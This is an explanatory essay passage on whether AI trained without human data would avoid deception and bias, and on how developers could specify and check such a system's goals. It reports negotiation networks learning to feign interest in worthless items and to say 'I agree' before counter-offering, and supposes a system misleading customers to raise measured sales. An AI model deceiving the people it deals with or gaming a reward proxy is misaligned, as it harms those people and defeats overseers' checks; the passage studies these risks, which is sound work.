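A system with no human data would have no swindlers or blackmailers to imitate, and it would not pick up slurs or stereotypes from text. It would also start without the knowledge of people's fears and wishes that manipulation requires. No experiment has tested this argument directly. The improvement Tice and colleagues found after removing text about AI is consistent with it, but their filtered model still trained on 500 billion tokens of mostly human writing.

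The negotiation experiment gives a reason for doubt. The people in the training dialogues were generally honest, yet the networks learned to show interest in an item that was worthless to them and then give it up as a concession. Reward had made this rare tactic more common. The networks also sometimes began a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, probably because negotiations in the human data usually ended soon after those words.

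The networks that Lewis and colleagues studied had learned English from people, so the study can't show that deceit would arise without human data. But misleading an opponent is useful in any game with hidden information, whether or not a player has seen someone else do it. A system that learned by dealing with people could also discover which messages win agreement long before it learned why people object to being tricked. Prejudice could return too if the system's reward depended on biased human decisions, such as a company's past hiring.

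### How could developers specify and check its goals?

A few lines of code can specify the goal of Go, but no comparable formula exists for "don't mislead the customer". In Constitutional AI, a one-sentence principle can guide training because the language model that acts as judge has already learned from human text what the words mean. Without such a judge, developers would have to reward something a program can measure, such as completed sales, which misleading customers might also increase. Asking people to rate the system's conduct would bring in new human data, and using an existing language model as the judge would bring in the human data it was trained on.

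Checking the goals would be harder too. Developers could observe what the system did in tests, but they couldn't ask it why or read its reasoning. Looking inside the network would also be less informative. OpenAI's researchers recognised the "toxic persona" in their model partly by finding the human quotations that activated it. In a system trained without human text, researchers could still match internal activity to situations and actions, but they would have no such passages to help them interpret it.

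Unreadable reasoning matters little for some tasks. A proof checker can confirm a theorem in Lean even if nobody understands how the system found the proof. For a task such as advising a patient, developers might teach the system English afterwards so it could explain its decisions. That would reintroduce human data, and the explanations could be fluent but wrong. To reward accurate explanations, developers would need another way to find out the system's real reasons.
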